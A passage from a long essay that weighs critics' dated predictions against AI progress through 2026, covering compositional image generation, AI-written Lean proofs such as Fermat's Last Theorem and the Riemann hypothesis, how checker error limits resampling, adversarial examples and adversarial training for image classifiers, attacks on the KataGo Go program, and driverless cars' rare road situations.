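The Google model met all the requirements in a prompt less often than it would have if its success on each were independent of the others. One likely reason is that the requirements interfere with each other. Moving a sphere to satisfy one can break another, so the model has to arrange the whole scene at once. This fits Alexander's suggestion that planning is the missing skill. The evidence is weak, though, because only 25 prompts had three requirements and 25 had six, and those prompts may have used harder requirements, on average, than the prompts with just one.

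Another experiment tested planning more directly. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 had a strict score of 14.9 percent on *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark meant to be hard for the best image generators. Its score rose to 33.0 percent when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first. Rewriting by a different model, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference, so rewriting alone cannot explain the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol had presumably worked out part of the scene before the drawing began, much as the worked examples did for long commands on SCAN. OpenAI has built a similar step into ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026. The company describes a thinking mode that uses reasoning and tools to improve the final picture.

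### Image generators in 2026

Some of the famous failures no longer occur. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, shared a picture made by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. This is only one picture, and nobody knows how many other attempts would have failed.

Other single examples were failures. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”* (April 2026), Marcus found several wrong labels on a bicycle diagram from the same program, and a derailleur stuck in the back wheel of a tandem it drew for him. He granted that the average person could not draw the tandem either. The task also depends at least as much on knowing how bicycles work as on composition. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asked for a spider without its left front leg and got one missing a different leg. None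 of these tests repeated the fox prompt or the five characters on a stage.

Benchmarks give a better idea of the error rates. The older benchmark GenEval uses short prompts with one or two kinds of object. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge pictures that models made from these prompts. The share judged correct rose from 42.5 percent for a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion to 96.7 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They then wrote new prompts with three to ten parts, such as seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. The best of the eight models they tested got every part right on only 35.8 percent of these.

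Newer models do much better on tests of this sort. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), GPT-Image-2 scored 86.9 percent on prompts about the number, position and size of objects, while the smaller and older GPT-Image-1-mini scored 26.4. GPT-Image-2's poor results in the table above seem to conflict with this score, but Abraham and colleagues ran it at a low-quality setting to save money and drew only one picture per prompt. Many of its failures in their test were also simple miscounts. When they ignored the total number of objects, its success rate on single requirements rose from 58 to 83 percent.

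Google's Nano Banana Pro, also called Gemini-3-Pro-Image, had the best score on *GenOlympiad* without rewritten prompts, at 23.9 percent. *GenOlympiad*'s tasks also involve calculation, symbols and physical consistency, so not all of the errors are failures to combine parts.

### How both sides can be right

Vitor had objected that a specific task required general human intelligence. That stopped being plausible once a program had drawn those scenes, and similar ones that nobody had published in advance. Vitor agreed to the test, and GPT-4o did better than it required, though a defender could reply that Vitor wrote "truly solving", which five prompts cannot establish.

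Marcus said in 2022 that the general phenomenon mattered more than any specific prompt, so solving any one prompt does not refute his objection. Each time programs master prompts of a certain length, a critic can write a longer one without changing the objection. This makes Marcus's prediction for 2027 easy to satisfy. An illustrator working quickly and without checking would also make mistakes on a long enough list of details, so a fair test would limit the length of the prompts and give the same ones to careful people.

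Even with such a limit, the prediction was holding in the autumn of 2026. The best model that Abraham and colleagues tested failed four times out of five when given six requirements about a handful of colored blocks, which a patient person could satisfy with a pencil. That leaves plenty of room for improvement before the end of 2027. On single requirements, the same model failed about 15 percent of the time. That is good enough for someone who can pick the best of several pictures, but not for someone who has to use the first.

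## Mathematical proof, where a program can check the answer

Picking the one sound proof out of ten long ones is much harder for a person than picking the best of ten pictures, because a proof can look right and still contain a mistake that only an expert would find. But if the proofs are written in a language that a program can check, the program can pick out the sound one.

In a *formal proof*, every step follows from the foundations of mathematics by explicit rules of logic, and software confirms each one. The most popular system among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite. Formalizing an ordinary proof used to be very slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which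 concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years.

### Two dated doubts

In his 2022 open letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. The last, which required the most expertise, was that AI "will not be able to take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" and convert them into a form that a program can check.

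The other doubt came from Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who works on number theory and algebraic geometry. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize. Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. Besiroglu would win if the best models of March 2030 could write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals. The models would get no detailed mathematical guidance and could use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would be the judge.

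Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, a good bet for him only if he put the chance of losing below 25 percent. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt thought it "quite likely" that AI would be involved in such a paper by then. He doubted that it could produce one on its own.

Litt's doubt is a ceiling objection, because a few excellent papers would refute it. Marcus's forecast is closer to a tail objection because of the word "arbitrary". To refute it, a system would have to formalize nearly any proof it was given, so formalizing one famous proof would not be enough.

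### What happened in 2026

Litt changed his mind early. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him as writing in February, "I now expect to lose this bet." On August 1, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had produced significant results on several long-standing problems, and Litt conceded the following week. No AI-generated paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, and he told Be Giant that the condition was still unmet but that he expected AI to meet it very soon. He therefore conceded based on a forecast, but he was also the person who would have judged the outcome, and he lost money by conceding.

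A month later, Anthropic released a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. AI agents had written its 13.4 million lines in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, who writes the mathematics blog Xena, was running a five-year project, with a £1 million grant, to formalize a proof of the same theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reported that he had compiled the code and it passed the check. He did not think the formalization added anything to mathematics, because number theorists already trusted the proof. For him the news was that AI could formalize thousands of pages of published work so quickly.

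In October the company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem gives a complete list of these groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of AI agents to produce about 43 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The proof had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places, and the work also found many smaller errors.

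Both projects started from proofs that people had already found. No one had published an accepted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one on November 20, 2026. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035.

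A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a result in number theory and easily important enough for the *Annals*. But Litt's bet ruled out detailed guidance, and Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got far ahead near the end. The proof is therefore better evidence that Litt was right to concede than that AI had met his exact terms.

### Why a checker matters so much

Suppose that a model has one chance in 100 of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. Without help it is nearly useless, because a mathematician would have to read about 99 wrong proofs for every right one. Now let the model try 500 times and send every attempt to a perfect checker, which accepts all right proofs and rejects all wrong ones. The chance of at least one success is then

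pass@500 = 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

The 495 or so wrong proofs cost computing time and do no other harm.

A small flaw in the checker changes the result completely. Suppose that it still accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. If *p* is the model's chance of being right on one attempt, then

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With *p* and *f* both at 0.01, the share is 0.01 / 0.0199, or about one half. This share does not depend on the number of attempts. Five million attempts make it practically certain that the checker will accept something, but about half of the accepted answers will still be wrong.

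| Wrong answers the checker accepts (f) | Share right if p = 0.5 | Share right if p = 0.01 | Share right if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A checker is useful only if it accepts wrong answers at a rate well below the model's success rate. A mediocre checker is good enough for easy problems, but when a model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, about half the answers that pass will be wrong even if the checker catches 99.9 percent of wrong answers.

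Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming. Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run it on sample inputs and compare the output with the right answer. A wrong program passes if the tests miss the inputs on which it fails. Stroebl and colleagues had models of different strengths write at least 200 programs for each problem in the HumanEval benchmark. They kept the programs that passed the benchmark's own tests, then ran those on a much larger hidden set of tests.

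Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the first tests and fail the hidden ones. Some of the weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited tries. Problems with poor tests caused most of the effect, as expected from the formula.

Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm from each wrong program that passed the check. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if computing was free. A model tends to solve the easy problems in its first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

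They class proof checkers separately, as verifiers that never accept a wrong answer, and point out that most fields have no such verifier. Unlike a test of finished work, Lean can also check each lemma, or intermediate result, on its own, so a model can keep the lemmas that pass and retry the rest. If a proof has 1,000 lemmas and a model has a 90 percent chance of proving each one, its chance of proving them all in one pass is practically zero. With up to ten independent attempts per lemma, that chance rises above 0.999999. Real proofs are harder because the model also has to find 1,000 true lemmas that together prove the theorem.

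### What Lean does not check

Lean checks that the code proves the formal statement it contains, but somebody still has to check that this is the statement they meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows the numbers to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement weaker than intended would be more dangerous, because Lean could accept a proof of the weaker statement.

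Such slips can be hard to spot in advanced mathematics. The definitions behind Axiom's classification theorem take up around 5,600 lines. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 simple groups that belong to no infinite family. He considered the proof the best evidence that the statement was right, presumably because a statement that listed the wrong groups would be very unlikely to have a proof.

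"Checked in Lean" also doesn't always mean that a paper's main theorem was checked. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything.

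Lean itself has had at least one bug that affected its soundness, meaning its guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs, so mathematicians checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in several ways. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers by different programmers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. One of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in under half an hour, according to a log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Together, these checks bring *f* about as close to zero for this theorem as anyone knows how to make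 it.

Few theorems will get that much attention. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, doubts that this will matter, because he sees no reason models could not check statements and definitions. They may well do it better than tired people. But a model that judges whether two statements mean the same thing is an imperfect checker, and the formula above applies to it.

### Whether Marcus's forecast has failed

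Most of the evidence from 2026 counts against the forecast. Besides the two famous theorems, Hales lists a project in which a group at Meta used AI to formalize a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks, and calls the technique "a practical reality". Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. AI can also formalize ordinary research papers. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* catalogs research papers that AI has formalized, with a warning that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

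The difficulty is the word "arbitrary". Marcus used the same task again in December 2024, as one of ten in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The bet ends in 2027. Litt, who had not yet made his own bet, raised concerns about the mathematical task and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it. Marcus and Brundage then made it more specific. The AI would have to formalize all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics. The papers could rely only on theorems and definitions that were already in formal libraries or could be covered in a limited amount of extra reading.

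None of the projects above was a trial of this kind. Companies chose most of the material, often had their own staff work on it, and announced the successes, so a failure rate can't be calculated from these projects. A system that could formalize 90 percent of suitable papers would have only about a 12 percent chance of formalizing all 20. It would need a success rate of nearly 97 percent to have an even chance.

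*AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) gives a better idea of where current models fail. Its 341 tasks come from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians wrote the formal statements, and the AI had to translate the ordinary proofs into Lean, building any definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked. The leading models tended to struggle with the same tasks, and their success depended less on the area of mathematics than on whether they could build the missing material. The amended test largely avoids this problem because its papers have to rest on existing libraries, which are growing quickly. AI may therefore be closer to 20 out of 20 than its failures on the benchmark suggest.

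A strict judge could also question whether Anthropic's code is faithful enough to the published arguments, since it does not convert them line by line. For *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had AI agents compare parts of the code with the papers behind it. The code follows the broad classical strategy, but some intermediate results cover only the special case that the proof needs, and others use different definitions. Asher found no mathematical errors, and the theorem is secure.

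The original forecast will probably fail, and well before 2029. It is less certain that AI already meets the amended condition, since one failure in 20 would miss it. The judges of the 2027 bet may count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it, provided it would require no more than about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work.

Because Lean rejects invalid proofs, a system taking the test could try each paper as often as its budget allowed and would need to succeed only once. Most of Marcus's tail objection therefore becomes a question of whether the system can find a valid proof at all. The remaining risk is that a formal statement does not match the paper's.

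### How much of mathematics this covers

When Litt made his bet, he assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. By August he thought this was "definitely not true". He told Be Giant that the high-quality work models were doing was "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". He thought models still lacked many of the skills people use, but could often do without those skills because they were so far ahead in others, such as knowledge.

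Models seemed to be solving the problems that happened to suit them. Litt noted that three groups, at least two of them using AI, had found very similar proofs of a conjecture by Feige at almost the same time, and that Anthropic had replicated many of OpenAI's recent results. If models from different companies keep solving the same problems, a list of their successes provides little information about the problems they don't solve.

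The Riemann hypothesis weakens this explanation. Yudkowsky argued that until then one could reasonably suspect AI of solving the famous problems that were easier for it, but that for decades people had named this one in advance as the sign to watch for. The result also came three months after Litt's remark about a sliver, so the sliver is probably larger now. It still contains only problems that somebody can state precisely and whose solutions a program can recognize. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, build theories and explain why a proof works, and Lean cannot check any of that work.

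Litt dropped his objection about a performance ceiling within 18 months because models had improved faster than he expected. That fits the hypothesis, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from scaling. The formal proofs came from newer models, often run in large groups, and a symbolic program checked their output. Critics who wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic tools can therefore claim some credit.

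The case does not show that models have stopped making mistakes, because a model can make mistakes and still succeed when a checker catches them. Proofs that no program has checked give a rough idea of how often models still err. About 400 of the papers that OpenAI released in October had no Lean code, and three of those, fewer than one in 100, have since been retracted because of a sign error. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), all experienced Lean users, likewise consider AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. But the three retractions reflect only the errors that people have found so far, and few people have had time to read the papers.

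## Inputs chosen to make a model fail: image classifiers and Go programs

An attacker can search for an input that makes a model fail, much as a model with a proof checker can try a theorem 500 times and keep the one attempt that works. If a model is right 99 percent of the time, someone who tries 500 random inputs will almost certainly find a failure. Attackers can usually do much better than random search, because they can calculate which changes to an input will do the most harm.

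### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed or chosen on purpose to make a model fail. For image classifiers the definition is exact. Let *x* be a photograph, stored as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each color at each point, and let *y* be its correct label. The loss *L* measures the network's error and is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker looks for the change *d* that makes

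L(x + d, y)

as large as possible, without changing any number in the photograph by more than a limit ε (epsilon). If the network then gives *x* + *d* the wrong label, *x* + *d* is an adversarial example. The limit is supposed to keep the change so small that the correct label stays the same.

A standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. An attacker may usually change each number by at most 8, a limit written as 8/255. Counting only whole-number changes, that allows about 10^3780 versions of each photograph. Accuracy under attack is a form of worst-case accuracy, so it depends on all of these versions, while average accuracy depends only on the original.

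A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs can differ greatly from its accuracy under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this test, includes two networks with almost the same ordinary accuracy, 93.79 and 93.68 percent. Under attack, one classifies 0.26 percent of the photographs correctly and the other 73.71 percent.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), explained how such small changes can do so much damage. Consider a unit that multiplies each of *n* input numbers by a weight and adds up the results, and let *m* be the average size of the weights. An attacker who moves every number by ε in the more harmful direction changes the total by

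ε × n × m

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are about equal in size, they typically move the total by only ε × √n × m, which for 3,072 numbers is about 55 times less than deliberately chosen changes would move it. Deep networks are more complicated, but their designers make many of the parts behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. A network can therefore do well on ordinary photographs, and even on noisy ones, and still have no protection against an attacker.

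### Early predictions

Goodfellow and colleagues thought the weakness could be fixed. They compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, whose false fronts look convincing only from the expected direction, but they also called the flaw "an opportunity to fix it". They pointed to a theorem that a network with enough units can represent any function as closely as one likes, including one that ignores small changes. They acknowledged that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function.

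They also tried training a network on adversarial examples as a remedy. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate under their attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise instead left the error rate between 86 and 91 percent, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

Three years later, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that some recent findings suggested the problem "may be an inherent weakness of deep learning models". But their own experiments led them to conclude that "secure neural networks are within reach".

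Some theorists were less hopeful. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) cites 2018 papers with titles such as *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* and *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* It also cites a 2019 explanation that networks rely on patterns that help predict the label but that an attacker can easily disturb. If that is right, training for average accuracy encourages the weakness.

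The prediction that attacks will keep succeeding is a tail objection under the sorting rule, because only a low failure rate under attack could refute it.

### Training on the attacks

The leading entries on RobustBench use a method called adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it. For CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labeled training photographs and make a small random change to each.
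2. For every number in each photograph, calculate whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error.
3. Move every number by 2 in the more harmful direction. If a number is now more than 8 away from its original value, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times. Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce its error on the changed photographs, keeping the original labels.
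6. Go on to the next batch, so that the attacks always target the network in its current state.

In mathematical terms, the attacker's search for the largest loss sits inside the ordinary search for good parameters:

choose the parameters that minimize the average, over all photographs, of the largest L(x + d, y) that any permitted d can produce

If this average were close to zero, permitted changes could fool the network on at most a few of the training photographs. Nobody can try every *d*, so the method depends on the strength of the attack in steps 2 to 4. Mądry and colleagues showed this by training the same network in three ways and testing each version on the CIFAR-10 test photographs.

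| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under a one-step attack | Accuracy under a many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Many-step attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on one-step attacks did better on those attacks than on ordinary photographs. One-step attacks produce a narrow range of changes, and the network had learned to recognize them. It got nothing right when the attacker took more steps, so anyone who tested it only with one-step attacks would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

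Training on many-step attacks gave real protection but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points. Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it. In their test, making the network's layers ten times as wide raised accuracy under the many-step attack from 43.7 to 45.8 percent.

### Accuracy under attack since 2018

RobustBench tests each network with four attacks. The table lists the best leaderboard entry up to each year, at the limit of 8/255.

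| Year | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Accuracy under attack rose by 22 points between 2018 and 2020 but by only eight in the next four years. The 2024 network was still first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked it first in June. Ordinary accuracy also improved over the whole period, so researchers did not simply trade it for accuracy under attack.

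Networks trained to resist attack are still less accurate on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard with networks of the same or similar design that lacked such training, and found that their ordinary accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. The best ordinary network for CIFAR-10 gets 99.5 percent right. The best network on RobustBench makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered photographs, although part of that gap comes from differences in design. The problem also occurs with larger pictures. On ImageNet, where the limit is half as large, the 30 networks in Bunzel's comparison averaged 73 percent ordinary accuracy and 47 percent under attack.

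All the figures for accuracy under attack are upper bounds, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because a stronger attack might find failures that known attacks miss. This has happened repeatedly. One 2021 entry on RobustBench fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent when its evaluators added another attack. Another entry would have set a record with 75.28 percent, but an attack adapted to its design lowered its score to 73.10 percent. Bunzel still listed it at 75.28 percent in July 2026.

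### How far computing power helps

The 2024 record came from a study of scaling. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial photographs, which image generators had produced in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula to the results. With *N* for the number of parameters and *D* for the number of training photographs, it is

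loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. *E* is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Better artificial photographs reduce *E*, so Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated *E* for a generator whose output perfectly matched real photographs.

The formula indicated that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too little data. With the same computing budget as an earlier record holder, a network less than a third of the size did about one point better. A larger budget then produced the record of 73.71 percent.

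The long-range forecast was that accuracy under attack would rise slowly and level off near 90 percent, even with perfect artificial data. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the record network.

This forecast implies a performance ceiling for scaling with 2024 methods, and nobody can afford to test it directly. It extrapolates far beyond the largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, and a better training method could change the formula. The lack of a new record since then only weakly supports the forecast, because researchers may have moved on to other problems. Salvatore and colleagues describe this problem as an old one and call for renewed interest in it.

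Scaling without adversarial training has helped even less against such inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifiers, found that the attacks in RobustBench cut accuracy to less than 10 percent for nearly all models without such training. Salvatore and colleagues found the same underlying weakness in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with text from a very large data set.

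They also offer an explanation. For each category, they studied the set of images that a network puts in that category with more than 90 percent confidence. Real photographs of cats vary in perhaps 10 to 20 independent ways, but the images that an ordinary network confidently labels as cats vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible ways. Most of these images look like noise to a person. Because the set extends in nearly every direction, it passes close to almost any image, so a tiny change can move a photograph of a dog into it.

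Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 networks. Those with higher accuracy under attack had sets that varied in fewer ways, but even the best networks had sets that varied in about 250 ways. They conclude that solving the problem requires reducing this number to the human level. A correlation cannot prove that, since adversarial training might shrink the sets and improve resistance independently. The researchers expect that making language models behave well on all possible inputs may be even harder.

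The optimism of 2017 has not been justified so far. Better training has removed a large share of the failures, which counts against anyone who thought the weakness could not be reduced, but an attacker can still make the best network on the leaderboard fail on about one in four photographs.

### Attacks that also fool people

A common reply is that people make mistakes on such images too. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by asking three members of their team to label the 2,629 altered photographs, out of 10,000, that their record-setting network got wrong. On average, the three labeled about 64 percent correctly, 25 percentage points lower than their score on the original versions.

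If people would also have been right about every photograph that the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46 percent, almost exactly where the formula predicted that networks would level off. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that part of the remaining error came from the test itself, because some changes had altered the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. They classed 727 of the 2,629 photographs as invalid for this reason. In 39 percent of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had in effect turned the picture into one of a different animal or vehicle.

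The reply accounts for a little more than a quarter of the network's failures. Without the invalid photographs, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49 percent and the estimate for people to 96.46 percent. The estimate for people is generous, since a photograph counted as valid largely because people had labeled it correctly. It is also based on a very small and unrepresentative sample of three members of the research team. But the network failed on 1,902 photographs that at least some of them, or GPT-4, could identify.

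The comparison is unfair to the network in one respect. The attack used the network's internal calculations to find its weak points, and no one can do that to a person. The photographs that misled people were made to fool the network, and misled people only as a by-product. In earlier experiments that Bartoldson and colleagues describe, attacks on ordinary networks misled people only when they had very little time to look, while attacks on more resistant networks could mislead them even when they had longer. An attack designed to fool people might be more effective.

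### Beating a superhuman Go program

The argument over labels doesn't arise in Go, because the rules determine who won. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself, so its training continually tested it for weaknesses. It also played far better than any human. If high average performance protected a program against attack, KataGo should have been protected.

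Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program started from random play, faced early and weak versions of KataGo first, and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate improved. It learned only from its own moves, and KataGo did not change in response. It could get the KataGo network's evaluation of any position but could not see the network's parameters.

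The first version of the attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring system KataGo used. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, choosing its moves without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

To rule out wins that could be dismissed as a technicality, Wang and colleagues prohibited KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, then trained a new attacker. This attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and fail to detect that the attacker was about to capture the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo playing without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7 percent) when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play much better than the best humans. The attacker still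 won 72 percent of games against the original KataGo searching 10 million positions per move. Searching more positions helped KataGo, but even an enormous increase produced only a modest improvement.

The attacking program beat KataGo, but it played Go so badly that a human amateur with no chance against KataGo could beat it. These results don't fit a single ranking by average strength.

The same attacker also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use its strategy themselves. The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack.

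*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to defend KataGo. These were training it on hand-built positions that illustrate the attack, training it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and replacing its network architecture. Some defenses stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically against it.

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring of stones. Although the defenders knew what kind of mistake to look for, their programs learned to avoid only particular examples of it. The network trained on one-step attacks had failed in much the same way. These experiments are strong evidence for the part of the hypothesis that concerns tail objections, because they show that a program can play Go far better than any person and still be unreliable.

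### Whether an attacker is a fair test

A classifier with zero accuracy under attack can still be useful, because ordinary users do not search for the worst possible input. The network on RobustBench that had no adversarial training classifies about 95 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, and random noise would rarely produce the precise pattern that an attacker needs. Accuracy under attack is also a poor measure of failures that nobody sought out, such as a driverless car's mistakes on an unusual road.

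The usual test also gives the attacker full knowledge of the network. Mądry and colleagues measured how much this knowledge matters, using the same seven-step attack each time. Their network classified 50.0 percent of photographs correctly when the attacker used the network itself to calculate the changes, 64.2 percent when the attacker had to use a separately trained copy, and 86.0 percent when that copy had no adversarial training. With no attack, the network classified 87.3 percent correctly.

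In other ways the test is too easy. Real attackers can make changes larger than 8/255, and a network that resists one kind of change may not resist another. In a later version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues reported that if the attacker could change a few pixel values by a lot and the rest by a little, their network for handwritten digits was much weaker than it had first seemed. Keeping a model's parameters secret does not guarantee safety either, since the Go attacker beat programs it had never trained against.

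These failures matter more when someone gains from causing them. People have reason to try to fool software that detects malicious programs or recognizes faces at a border, and they may need only one input that works. A student who uses KataGo to study ordinary games will rarely come across its blind spot, but an opponent who knows about the ring of stones can try to set it up in every game.

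## Driverless cars and rare road situations

Driverless cars encounter strange situations in traffic even though people rarely try to exploit their weaknesses. For example, a mattress may fall off a truck, or a police officer may wave cars through a red light. Critics argued that there are too many such situations for a car to learn them one by one.

### The warning and the promises

Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that in 2016 he suggested outliers, or unusual cases, would be a serious and stubborn problem for driverless cars. He made much the same point two years later in a remark about Manhattan traffic.

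Simple arithmetic shows why the worry was reasonable. If there were 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car met each kind once every 100 million miles on average, it would meet an odd situation about every 10,000 miles. After 100 million miles, about 37 percent of the kinds would still not have come up, so the car would meet a new kind about every 27,000 miles. After 300 million miles, it would meet a new kind about every 200,000 miles. If some kinds are much rarer than others, as seems likely, the later improvement would be slower.

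This calculation assumes that a network must learn each kind of situation separately. But a driver who has never seen a mattress on a freeway still knows to avoid it, and a network that could generalize as well as people do would not need an example of every situation. The objection therefore depends on how far a network can generalize beyond its training examples, which SCAN was also designed to test.

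Industry executives expected quick success. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of roughly 20 predictions about driverless cars that were current in 2017. Twelve had failed by the start of 2021, according to Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*. In April 2019, Elon Musk also predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none at the end of that year. By the start of 2026, 18 of the predictions on Brooks's list had come due and none had come true, according to Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

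In 2021 Brooks blamed the delay on "the long tail of out of the ordinary situations". He added that fairly common parts of city and freeway driving also caused some of the trouble.

### Scoring Brooks's own predictions

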